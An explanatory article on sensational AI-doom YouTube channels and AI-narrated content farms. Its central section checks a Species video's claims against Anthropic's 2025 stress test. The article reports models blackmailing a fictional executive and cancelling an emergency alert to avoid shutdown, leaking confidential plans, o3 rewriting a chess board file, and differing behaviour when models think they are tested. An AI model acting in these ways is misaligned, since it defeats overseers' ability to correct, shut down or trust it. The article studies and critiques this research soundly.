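# Sensational AI Doom Videos and AI-Narrated Content Farms on YouTube

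## What these videos are and how they earn money

Since the early 2020s, YouTube channels about the dangers of artificial intelligence have drawn audiences in the millions. Their subjects include robots, autonomous weapons, chatbots that misbehave in laboratory tests, and imagined futures in which AI takes power from people. Researchers disagree about how serious these dangers are. Most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI is an imminent danger to humanity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), while advocacy groups respond that the pace of AI development should make the public more receptive to their warnings.

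A *sensational AI-risk video* is one whose title, images or script make an AI danger seem more certain, more immediate or more deliberate than its sources do. The definition depends on *fidelity*, meaning how accurately and completely a video represents its sources. A frightening video may therefore be faithful if the paper it covers is frightening, and a calm tone doesn't guarantee fidelity.

*AI slop* is low-effort content that people make in bulk with generative AI. A *content farm* is an operation that produces many cheap videos or pages to earn advertising money, with little regard for accuracy. Content farms existed before generative AI, and in the 2000s they paid freelance writers a few dollars an article.

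### The parts of a typical video

Viewers first see a video's title and thumbnail (the small still image beside it). The *Species* page in the channel directory Social Discovery lists recent titles from one of the best-known alarming channels, including "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown" and "The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War - A Realistic Scenario". Another, "Something Strange Is Happening.", doesn't name a subject. A second channel, Digital Engine, appeals to authority by repeatedly mentioning "experts", "top experts" and the "Godfather of AI" in its titles and descriptions, which the analytics site LunarCrush reproduces.

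The opening line is usually urgent too. PolitiFact's *From farming to doomsday prepping* describes this technique on a 2023 channel unrelated to AI. Its host, a former farming creator named Humphrey, made an inflammatory claim in the title or thumbnail, then opened with words such as "Something big is happening right now." Fatima Gaw, who studies disinformation networks at Northwestern University, told PolitiFact that presenting material as breaking news is a way to grab attention. Two of the Species titles open with "It Begins:", which has much the same effect.

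Video makers then add pictures, music and a voice. Digital Engine's video descriptions credit robot demonstrations by companies such as Boston Dynamics, and interviews with scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI. Video makers often fill the gaps with stock footage (generic clips that anyone can license) and play tense music underneath. The voice may be a person's or *synthetic narration*, a voice-over that text-to-speech software produces.

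Some videos use both. In 2022 Digital Engine staged "interviews" in which a computer-generated avatar spoke answers from GPT-3, an early language model. In the description of one such video, the channel insisted that its makers never change the AI's words, and linked to the chat records. Another video's title announced a robot that "terrifies officials", but in the description the channel asked viewers not to feel anxious, since the AI in the video "obviously isn't dangerous".

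### Three groups of channels

Species and Digital Engine are alarming channels run by named people. Drew Spartz makes Species, whose full name is *Species | Documenting AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is software that could match people at most mental work.) The channel has more than 300,000 subscribers, and its videos average 18 minutes. Spartz draws on research papers from AI companies. John Leaver, who lives in the United Kingdom, hosts Digital Engine, according to Libsyn's advertising listing *Digital Engine*. The listing offers sponsors about a million views per monthly video and an audience that is 95% male. Leaver also runs two related channels, Pindex and Inside AI, according to the forum list *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days*. Digital Engine's video descriptions link to papers, open letters and full interviews. Unlike a content farm's audience, its viewers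 can check a claim against these sources, but the links don't correct an exaggerated title.

Other channels mass-produce videos with synthetic narration. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that covered Russia's war in Ukraine with synthetic anchors, fabricated headlines and scripts written by language models. One of its channels, Expert News, claimed in a video on January 2, 2026 that a Russian attack had fully destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

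The remaining group is careful explainers, such as Robert Miles, whose channel explains technical research on AI safety to general audiences. Abramovitch and Chen (2025) compared the cost-effectiveness of such channels in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, and nearly everyone they asked to name an AI safety YouTuber thought of Miles first. The directory *Media channels* lists Miles beside Rational Animations, which makes animated films on AI safety and related causes. Both are *safety creators*, video makers who aim to inform the public about risks from advanced AI. Spartz is one too, at least by intention, and it is not always easy to tell alarming videos from careful ones. AI in Context, a channel run by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, aims for "high production documentary storytelling" (Messinger and Floyd, 2026, *New Video*). Its first video dramatized a takeover scenario,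 a step-by-step story of how advanced AI might seize power from humans, and passed ten million views.

Whether a video is sensational is independent of whether its narrator is synthetic. 404 Media's *AI Generated Boring History Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes deliberately dull videos for people who want to fall asleep. One two-hour video from the channel Sleepless Historian had 2.3 million views and a synthetic British narrator, whose voice broke into a long meaningless syllable after an hour and a quarter. Sensational scripts can also have human narrators. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reports on a video business that pays actors to read scripts written with AI. In one video, watched by more than 474,000 people, "William", a middle-aged man at a kitchen table, read a script about New York's mayor panicking over a "Celebrity Exodus".

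William also shows that a mass producer can put a face on screen. A *faceless channel* is one on which no presenter appears. People, software or both may make it, so the lack of a face doesn't prove that a channel is a farm. Rational Animations, which uses animation instead of a presenter, has spent more than any farm would. When Abramovitch and Chen made their calculations, it had spent about $4.4 million in grants, more than all the other channels they examined combined.

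### How YouTube chooses what to show

Most of these channels depend on recommendations, the videos that YouTube places on a viewer's homepage and in the "Up Next" panel. YouTube explained in a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, that recommendations bring in more viewing than subscriptions or searches. Its software predicts what each person will want to watch by comparing their viewing habits with those of similar viewers.

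Clicks are one input to YouTube's recommendation system. YouTube found in 2011 that clicks alone were a poor guide, because people clicked on a promising title, discovered the video was something else, and left. In 2012 it added watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. Views immediately fell by 20%, a loss the company says it accepted to make viewers more satisfied.

People can regret videos they spent a long time watching, so YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts watch time as "valued" only when the rating is four or five. Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings, and it checks those predictions against survey answers held out of training. YouTube also takes shares, likes and dislikes into account.

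YouTube also demotes some videos. It says it began demoting sensationalistic tabloid material in 2015, and that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted material of this kind. In 2019 it started demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, using software trained on human evaluators' judgments of whether a video was inaccurate, misleading or harmful. YouTube's examples of such videos make plainly false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Speculative stories about the future and real experiments with exaggerated titles are harder to mark as false, so it is far from clear that this system would demote many sensational AI-risk videos.

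All of this is the company's own, now old, description of its product. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, disputes the claim that satisfaction comes first and argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

### How creators test titles and thumbnails

Creators can test up to three titles, three thumbnails or three combinations of the two on one video to see which works best, according to YouTube's help page *A/B test titles & thumbnails*. YouTube shows the versions to different viewers at the same time for up to two weeks. If one version clearly wins, everyone sees it from then on. Otherwise the first version stays, unless the creator picks another. The tool works on both old and new videos. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Title A/B Testing Rolls Out Globally To Creators* reports that title tests are now open to every creator with access to YouTube's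 advanced features.

The winner is the version with the most watch time, which can differ from the version with the best *click-through rate*, the share of people who click after seeing a title and thumbnail. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people see each of two titles. The plainer title gets 50 clicks, and those viewers stay eight minutes on average, for a total of 400 minutes of watch time. The louder title gets 80 clicks, but its viewers feel misled and leave after four minutes, for a total of 320 minutes, so it loses the test despite its higher click-through rate.

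This gives some protection against empty clickbait but much less against exaggeration, because a title that overstates a study doesn't hurt the creator if the video still holds its audience. Many outside testing tools lack even this protection, since they often optimize for clicks alone and show the versions one after another.

Creators believe that changing a title by hand can also greatly affect how many views a video gets. Spartz told an audience in Berkeley that a Species video about an Anthropic experiment flopped at first, then reached ten million views after "murder" replaced "blackmail" in its title.

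### What ten million views are worth

YouTube shares advertising money with creators it admits to its Partner Program. It pays them 55% of net advertising revenue from their ordinary videos. For Shorts, its brief vertical videos, it allocates each creator part of a common pool and pays them 45% of that amount.

People in the trade quote two rates, and confusing them can badly distort an estimate of earnings. CPM, or cost per mille, is what advertisers pay for 1,000 showings of an ad. RPM, or revenue per mille, is what the creator receives per 1,000 views of the video, counting views without ads, after YouTube takes its share. YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* gives the example of a video with 5,000 views, of which 1,000 carry one ad and 500 carry two, for a total of 2,000 ads. If advertisers pay $7 for these, the CPM is $3.50. The creator's 55% share is $3.85, which over 5,000 views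 gives an RPM of $0.77.

Real rates are usually private, but Spartz gave his in an Effective Altruism Forum comment, collected in *All of Drew Spartz's Comments + Replies*. He writes that he made roughly $7 per 1,000 views on his longest video, which ran 40 minutes, and $4 on his shortest, which ran ten. The longer video earned more per view because YouTube had time to show more ads.

At $4 to $7 per 1,000 views, ten million views earn $40,000 to $70,000. Spartz uses the term CPM in the comment, but "I made" suggests money he received. If the figures were instead what advertisers spent per 1,000 views, his 55% share would be $22,000 to $38,500. Both ranges are estimates from two of his videos, and what a hit actually earns depends on the season, the countries its viewers live in and how many of them see ads.

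Spartz estimates that sponsorship can pay five to ten times the advertising rate, which would mean $200,000 to $700,000 for ten million views. A creator would seldom get that much from sponsors for a surprise hit, because they usually agree on a price before anyone knows how many people will watch. Digital Engine advertises the learning site Brilliant and the news service Ground News, and asks viewers for donations through Patreon. Nonprofits also pay for some videos. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects to develop AI safety content, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

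Spartz told Abramovitch and Chen that he had spent $100,000 on all his videos up to 2025, or $200,000 counting a year of his own time. Ads on a single video with ten million views would repay a good part of that. AI in Context spent about $126,000 on one video, including staff time, and ten million views at Spartz's ad rates would not cover it. Most of the channels in the comparison relied on donations. A content farm makes each video so cheaply that even a small audience can cover its cost.

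### Stress tests

Creators get much of their raw material free because AI laboratories publish it. This material includes *stress tests*, experiments that put an AI model in an extreme invented situation to see whether it will misbehave. Researchers write the scenario, give the model a goal and some means of acting, and record what it does, often over many runs. In the *blackmail experiment*, which Anthropic published in 2025, models facing replacement in a fictional company could threaten to expose an executive's affair.

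A stress test can show that a model will do something harmful under certain conditions. It cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, where the conditions are different and usually much milder, just as a car maker's crash test shows how the body crumples but not how often drivers hit walls.

A company can have practical and political reasons to publicize its own product's failures. A fault that researchers find by testing a model in a fictional office can be corrected before it turns up in a real one, and publication lets other laboratories try the same test on their own models. Documented failures are also useful evidence for policymakers. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer, left Anthropic in 2022 to do research that could help them understand how AI can evade human control.

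A less generous explanation comes from political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and others, which accuse the AI safety community of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic, whose founders pledged to be more careful than their rivals. Anthropic replies that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. The motives can coexist, and none of them determines whether a given result is sound. At the Berkeley event, Ladish and the other panelists told creators to look for video ideas in research papers, including those from the companies the panelists hope to see regulated.

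## The blackmail experiment and a ten-million-view video about it, claim by claim

Spartz based his ten-million-view video on a study that Anthropic published on June 20, 2025. He published a list of his sources, and a blogger posted a transcript, so anyone can compare his claims with the study's findings.

### What the researchers did

Anthropic described an early version of the test in May 2025 in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a document reporting how the developer tested the model. Testers gave the model access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Nolan (2025) reports for Fortune that the testers encouraged the model to reflect on the long-term consequences of its responses. They left it two real options,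 to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail, and in most runs it attempted blackmail.

The June study covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025), an article for the legal site Lawfare, describes the set-up. Each model worked as an email agent for a company, usually with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. One email showed that Kyle Johnson, a senior executive, planned to shut the model down and install a replacement. Another contained evidence of Johnson's affair. In some versions, further emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, so the model had reason to think persuasion wouldn't work.

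The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often each one used blackmail. The rates that most news reports repeated, 79% to 96%, come from just five of the 16 models, one from each of five companies. Meta's Llama 4 blackmailed in 12% of runs, according to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie*. In control versions without the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone.

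The researchers then tested a more extreme scenario, in which an accident traps Johnson in a server room where heat and lack of oxygen will soon kill him. An automatic alert goes out to the emergency services. The model can cancel the alert, but this power is meant for drills and false alarms, and the model's instructions forbid misusing it. *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison's post on a programming blog, reproduces the results for ten models. These models had instructions to promote American interests, while the planned replacement had different goals. The researchers left out any model that cancelled more than 1% of alerts in a control version that gave it no reason to let Johnson die.

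| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |
| Llama 4 | 12% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | – | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | – | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0% |

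A dash means that Nolan, Willison and Live Science give no figure. On average, the ten models in the server-room test cancelled the alert in 59% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate of the five models in the news reports but cancelled the alert more often than any other model, so neither rate works as a general score for how dangerous a model is.

In a further test, which Spartz leaves out of the video, the model faced no threat. Its company had changed direction in a way that conflicted with its assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked the model for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that nobody would replace the model for refusing, so fear of shutdown couldn't explain a leak. Salib reports that all 16 models leaked documents at least some of the time, from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's models.

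Anthropic acknowledged that the server-room scenario was "extremely contrived" and even less probable than the blackmail scenario. The researchers also wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real deployments usually offer other options. Willison quotes their warning about a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after Chekhov's advice that a gun on stage should eventually go off. The scenario placed the affair and the shutdown side by side, so a model may have used the affair because it was there. Anthropic added that it knew of no case of such behavior in real use, and that current models generally preferred ethical means when they had any.

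### One video, two titles

Playing in the World Game's blog post *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* links to the video and includes its transcript. Spartz's list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, links to the same video but still uses its earlier title, which had "blackmail" where the later one has "murder". The earlier title was also wrong, because the AI's target was a character the researchers had invented, not a researcher.

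The video's final title is "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown". It had about 10.8 million views by May 2026, according to the aggregator page *An Ai Tried To Kill A Human To Avoid Being Shut*. That page is a weak source, but its count is consistent with the ten million that Spartz gave to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A reaction video, Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, opens with nearly the same words as the title and then plays the original video's first lines.

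Spartz's list has 25 entries, each with a timestamp for the claim, and 13 of them point to Anthropic's own web page or the study's appendix, often with page numbers. These details make it much easier for a skeptical viewer to check the claims. For the two opening claims, that an AI blackmailed an employee and that an AI tried to murder one, Spartz instead cites news reports in Fortune and Newsweek.

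### What Spartz gets right

Most of the video's numbers are correct. Anthropic tested 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in more than 95% of runs, and several other models did so in about 80%. The threatening email Spartz reads out matches the one journalists quoted. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 canceled the alert more than half the time. Citing the appendix, Spartz also reports that a direct instruction not to exploit people's private affairs cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Live Science confirms the general finding that written safety instructions made the harmful behavior rarer but didn't end it.

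Even critics of this kind of research accept some of his supporting material. He describes how OpenAI's o3 model, when it was losing to a chess program, rewrote the file that stored the positions of the pieces. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, objects to how the chess study defined cheating. It still considers the claim about o3 warranted, because the model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

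Spartz also discloses that the blackmail was part of an experiment. He calls it an "experimental sting operation", speaks repeatedly of scenarios and tests, and near the end describes the setting as "safe and controlled". He tells viewers that they can read the prompts and run the code, both of which Anthropic published. But by the timestamps in his source list, the disclosure comes 39 seconds in, after the claims about blackmail and murder, so someone who sees only the title and the first half-minute will miss it. He never tells viewers that Kyle Johnson is fictional. He says that "an accident trapped the employee in a server room" and leaves them to work out that nobody was in danger.

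### Accurate figures without their context

The 96% is the share of 100 runs of one scenario in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. It is not a share of conversations, or of the occasions when a company replaces its software. A true rate anywhere between about 90% and 98% could easily produce 96 cases in 100 runs, so the figure measures fairly precisely what the model did in this scenario. More runs would narrow that range but would not show how the model behaves in other situations.

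To estimate how often blackmail happens in real offices, someone would also need to know how often a model there finds a secret, faces a threat and has no other way out, all at the same time. If, to use an invented figure, this happened in one deployment in a million and Claude behaved as it did in the test, it would blackmail someone in about one deployment in a million. Nobody has measured the real frequency. Spartz is right that the researchers ran the test "hundreds of times" if the runs for all the models are added together, but repeating the test doesn't show how often these conditions occur in real offices.

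Spartz also drops version numbers. He names "Claude Sonnet" among the models that tried to kill the employee more than 90% of the time, but that result was for Sonnet 3.6. Sonnet 4, a newer model, cancelled the alert in 22% of runs, and Sonnet 3.7 in none. The omission matters more because he soon adds that these are "the very same models that you use today". Later he asks how this can be happening to "every major model", but he hasn't mentioned Sonnet 3.7's zero, GPT-4.5's 7%, or Llama 4's 12% for blackmail.

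His account of the models' goals is also doubtful. He describes them as bland corporate aims such as promoting global cooperation, whereas Salib, Willison and Live Science report a goal of promoting American industry or American interests. In the server-room test, that goal conflicted with the replacement's goals, so the model stood to lose its position and see its assigned goal abandoned. Spartz's title mentions only the shutdown. In Spartz's defense, Salib reports high rates of misconduct even when the model had no explicit goal and its replacement would share its aims entirely.

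Spartz says that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 6.5% of the time when it believed it was in a test and 55% of the time when it believed the scenario was real, but this comparison needs more explanation than he gives it. The figures come from a separate version of the experiment, in which the researchers asked the model to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test, and then sorted the runs by what it wrote. In the passage Willison quotes, they report that the model blackmailed far more often when it *stated* that the scenario was real. This is a more careful claim than Spartz's claim about belief, because a model's written reasoning may not match whatever drives its behavior.

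The researchers also didn't control which runs the model would label as real, so the comparison shows that the label and the blackmail were correlated, but not whether the label caused the blackmail. Both rates are also far below 96%, which suggests that asking the question made blackmail rarer. Spartz instead concludes that the model hides its bad behavior when it thinks people are watching. Salib reaches a milder conclusion, that laboratory tests may understate how badly models would behave in real use. The worry is reasonable, but we can't infer a motive from the numbers alone.

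Spartz also draws on tests by Palisade Research, the nonprofit that Jeffrey Ladish founded. He overstates the results when he twice tells viewers that AIs will resist shutdown even when researchers explicitly order them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sometimes resisted, but most of the systems shut down as told, according to Live Science.

### Hints and neutral prompts

Six seconds into the video, Spartz says that no one told the AI to blackmail anybody and that the researchers "didn't even hint at it". No one did tell it to, but the claim about hints is false. The first source on his own list, Fortune (2025), reported in May that testers had prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions and had built the scenario to leave it only two real options.

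This article concerns the May test of Claude Opus 4, while most of Spartz's figures come from the June study, as a defender of the video could point out. For the claim about hints, Spartz cites the June study's appendix, which he labels as evidence of "neutral prompt design". But Summerfield and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the study's supplementary material. They say the researchers admit there that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal, put strong pressure on the model and otherwise encouraged the blackmail.

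Aengus Lynch, one of those authors, also wrote openly on social media about "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude", as quoted on the forum page *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* Spartz tells viewers that the researchers put "a ton of work" into avoiding any bias and that the prompts were "totally neutral". A scenario revised until it produces blackmail is not neutral, and although the researchers did do a lot of work, a good part of it went into finding a situation in which Claude would misbehave.

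Spartz has a partial defense. Salib compares the study with an earlier one, in which researchers told models to pursue their goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Anthropic's nudges were gentle by comparison, and Salib isn't sure that every version contained one. Spartz could have said that nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but that the researchers had set up an office scenario in which blackmail was almost the only way for a model to avoid replacement. This explanation would have taken a few seconds longer and would still have alarmed people.

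He also claims that the "godfathers of AI" endorse the results, but his list contains no source for this. It includes talks by Hinton and by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, both dated 2024, the year before the study. Hinton does share the general worry, but that is not the same as endorsing these results. In a July 2025 lecture, he cited a different stress test, in which a chatbot copied itself to another server, as evidence that the chatbot "really doesn't want to be shut down", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The magazine found that in that test, too, people had supplied the goal and insisted that the model achieve it at any cost.

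### "Literally tried to murder"

Sixteen seconds in, Spartz says that an AI model "literally tried to murder a company employee". The employee didn't exist, but that alone doesn't make the claim false. In English and American law, attempted murder generally requires an intention to kill and an act that goes beyond mere preparation, but the killing doesn't have to be possible. Someone who shoots into a dark bedroom, believing an enemy is asleep there, can be guilty even if the bed is empty. An actor who fires a blank at another actor on stage, knowing that nobody will die, isn't guilty of attempted murder.

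Cancelling the alert was certainly more than preparation, since nothing else in the story could have saved Johnson. Intention is harder to show, but the control version gives some evidence of it. The models in the results almost never cancelled the alert when they had no reason to kill Johnson, so confusion about how the alert worked can't explain the high cancellation rates. Their written reasoning also suggests intention. Salib quotes DeepSeek-R1 writing that stopping the alert was severe but guaranteed that the executive couldn't carry out the shutdown.

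The evidence that the models took Johnson for a real person is much weaker. Salib thinks it especially likely that they could tell the server-room scenario was fake. Summerfield and colleagues go further and compare a language model to an accomplished actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. In their view, the character's actions on stage don't predict what the actor will do after the play. If that is right, the models resemble the actor with the blank more than the gunman at the empty bed. It is also unsettled whether a language model can have the intent the law requires.

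Others besides Spartz have used the word "murder" for these results. Salib, a law professor, writes that the models attempted "murder" and, in a phrase close to Spartz's own, calls DeepSeek-R1 "the most murderous model". Willison noticed that Anthropic's published code includes a file named for a "murder classifier". But Salib's article mentions simulations in its subheading, and explains that the models may have no true intentions and that their acts were purposeful only in a behaviorist sense, meaning that they responded predictably to a threat. Spartz gives no such explanation and adds "literally", although the models only canceled an alert in a fictional scenario.

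### What a contrived test can prove

About a year later, David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the sharpest public attack on the study. In a television interview summarized in Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and that blackmail was "really the only logical result". In his view, the model was following instructions, and nobody had seen such behavior outside the laboratory. Sacks is a party to the dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he launched an AI super PAC and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Still, Lynch's post supports Sacks's point about the prompts.

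The rest of the attack is weaker. A model could always accept replacement, and Llama 4 did not blackmail anyone in 88% of runs. According to Live Science, Claude listed alternatives, including doing nothing, before it chose blackmail. The server-room results in particular are hard to explain as obedience, because the instructions forbade what most of the models did. Sacks's remark about real use covered only one year, and only cases that somebody had noticed and reported.

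Lynch also writes that the researchers tuned their prompts on Claude, then found that the same prompts led every other leading model to blackmail. This supports the study, because prompts that merely exploited a quirk of Claude's should have failed on other models. It doesn't rule out the Chekhov's gun explanation, though, since models that have learned from much the same novels and films might all finish the same story in the same way.

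Summerfield and colleagues make a more careful case than Sacks. They compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those experiments seemed successful until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that researchers who build menacing scenarios can fool themselves in a similar way.

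They suggest imagining a harmless version, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, then let it learn that another is better, and it wavers between the two. In their view this has the same structure as many of the scheming experiments, in which a model receives conflicting goals, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity. They accept that the blackmail study shows models can produce harmful behavior, but deny that it shows much about how inclined models are to do so, since nobody knows what would happen in a less contrived setting. They want stricter experiments because they take the danger seriously.

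Defenders of contrived tests usually say the tests aim to show that a behavior exists. One clear case, however odd the circumstances, refutes the claim that a model's safety training rules out blackmail. Anthropic similarly concluded that current safety training "does not reliably prevent" such behavior. The company later changed its training, and every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test, according to The Next Web (2026).

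The defense also doesn't depend on whether the models have intentions, because a blackmail email from a company's own software is a problem for the company either way. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the idea that chatbots have an instinct for survival, but she told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

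Salib generalizes from the results, arguing that situations like these arise often because companies are always replacing their models. Replacement is common, but the test also depended on a damaging secret and on gentler methods having failed. Salib concedes that many of the systems would have tried persuasion first if the emails hadn't ruled it out.

Like any stress test, the experiment can't show how often models would do such things in ordinary work, yet Spartz's conclusions depend on that frequency. He is predicting how models in general use will behave when he tells viewers that AIs "will resist being shut down" and that this isn't a problem today "only because we're still able to shut them down". If the researchers really had given no hint, the blackmail would have come from the models alone and one could expect to see it in any office, so his false claim about hints is more misleading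 than a wrong percentage would have been. The researchers gave a different reason for thinking blackmail was less likely in real offices, which was that models there usually have better options.

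## How findings change between the lab report, the headline and the video

Exaggeration can enter at any point between an experiment and a YouTube title. Researchers write a paper, a press office publicizes it, journalists write stories and headlines, and video makers work from whichever of these they have read. Spartz introduced the false claim about hints himself, but in other cases a video maker only repeats someone else's exaggeration. Psychologists have studied this chain most closely in health news, where they can compare hundreds of stories with the papers behind them.

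### Papers, press releases and news stories

The founding study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), came from Cardiff University. It compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and with 668 news stories. The researchers counted advice that was more direct than the paper's, causal claims based on correlations, and claims about people based on animal or cell studies. For instance, if a paper reported that wine drinkers get more cancer, the headline "Wine causes cancer" would count as exaggeration.

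Each of these kinds of exaggeration appeared in 33% to 40% of the press releases, and the news usually matched the press release. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated when the press release did and when it did not.

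| Type of exaggeration | 2011, exaggerated release | 2011, accurate release | 2014–15, exaggerated release | 2014–15, accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal results applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The link disappeared for exaggerated advice, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition is the reason. If a paper connects chocolate with better health and a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it, the definition counts the warning as exaggerated advice. The results for the other two types of exaggeration were much the same as before.

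This doesn't prove that press releases cause the exaggeration, because press officers and journalists might independently overstate the same tempting result. Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). Before each release went out, the researchers suggested wording that fitted the evidence, a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or only an irrelevant change such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse the suggestions.

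News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested better wording for the press release, and 52% when they hadn't. The gap is small partly because many press releases in the comparison group were already careful. When the researchers instead grouped the press releases by their final wording, the figures were 60% for careful releases and 32% for the rest. This second comparison is not randomized, so other differences between careful and careless press officers may explain some of the gap.

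The trial found no sign that more cautious press releases got less coverage. About 55% made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate claims. Sumner and colleagues had also found no clear sign that exaggeration increased coverage. Bratton and colleagues describe one exception, a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. These findings may not apply to YouTube, because a press officer has to interest a journalist, whereas a video's title has to attract viewers directly.

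Press officers may also have learned from the criticism. Bratton, Adams and colleagues found less causal overstatement in press releases after the 2014 study (*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, 2020), but the timing alone can't show that the study was responsible.

Fewer people have studied news about computer science. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, paired 800 findings from four fields with a news report or tweet about each. They asked people with degrees in the relevant field to judge how certain, general, causal and sensational each version was. In computer science, 43.5% of the reports sounded more certain than the paper and 18.5% turned a weaker claim into a causal one, both the highest shares among the four fields. Tweets were more general than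 the paper in 67% of pairs, compared with 42.5% for news stories, which suggests that the conditions on a finding are among the first details writers cut when space is short. But the judges often disagreed, especially about certainty in computer science, so these percentages are rough.

All of these researchers used the paper as their baseline, so they would miss any exaggeration in the paper itself. This matters in AI research, where about 52.5% of abstracts that evaluate AI models generalize from a particular model to "AI" as a whole, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Such generalizations can make AI sound weak as well as dangerous. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", which a journalist could write in good faith after reading such an abstract. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports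 that sensational wording in abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 words per 100 between 2015 and 2024.

None of these studies covers videos, for which the evidence consists of individual cases.

### The "doom trolling" charge

Sometimes the most alarming version of a claim comes from the company that makes the product. In 2026 Cal Newport, a computer scientist, called this "doom trolling" in a New York Times opinion piece, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*. In *Dear AI Companies*, a blog post about the piece, he imagines Ford warning in a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same in "When AI builds itself", a report on AI agents that might improve themselves beyond human control.

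Newport argues that if the companies believe their products could cause such harm, they should stop making them and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Serazio (2026) likewise argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction advertises how powerful the technology is.

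There is now fairly good evidence that many of the people giving these warnings mean them. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) quotes both men and finds their sincerity more disturbing than a sales trick would be.

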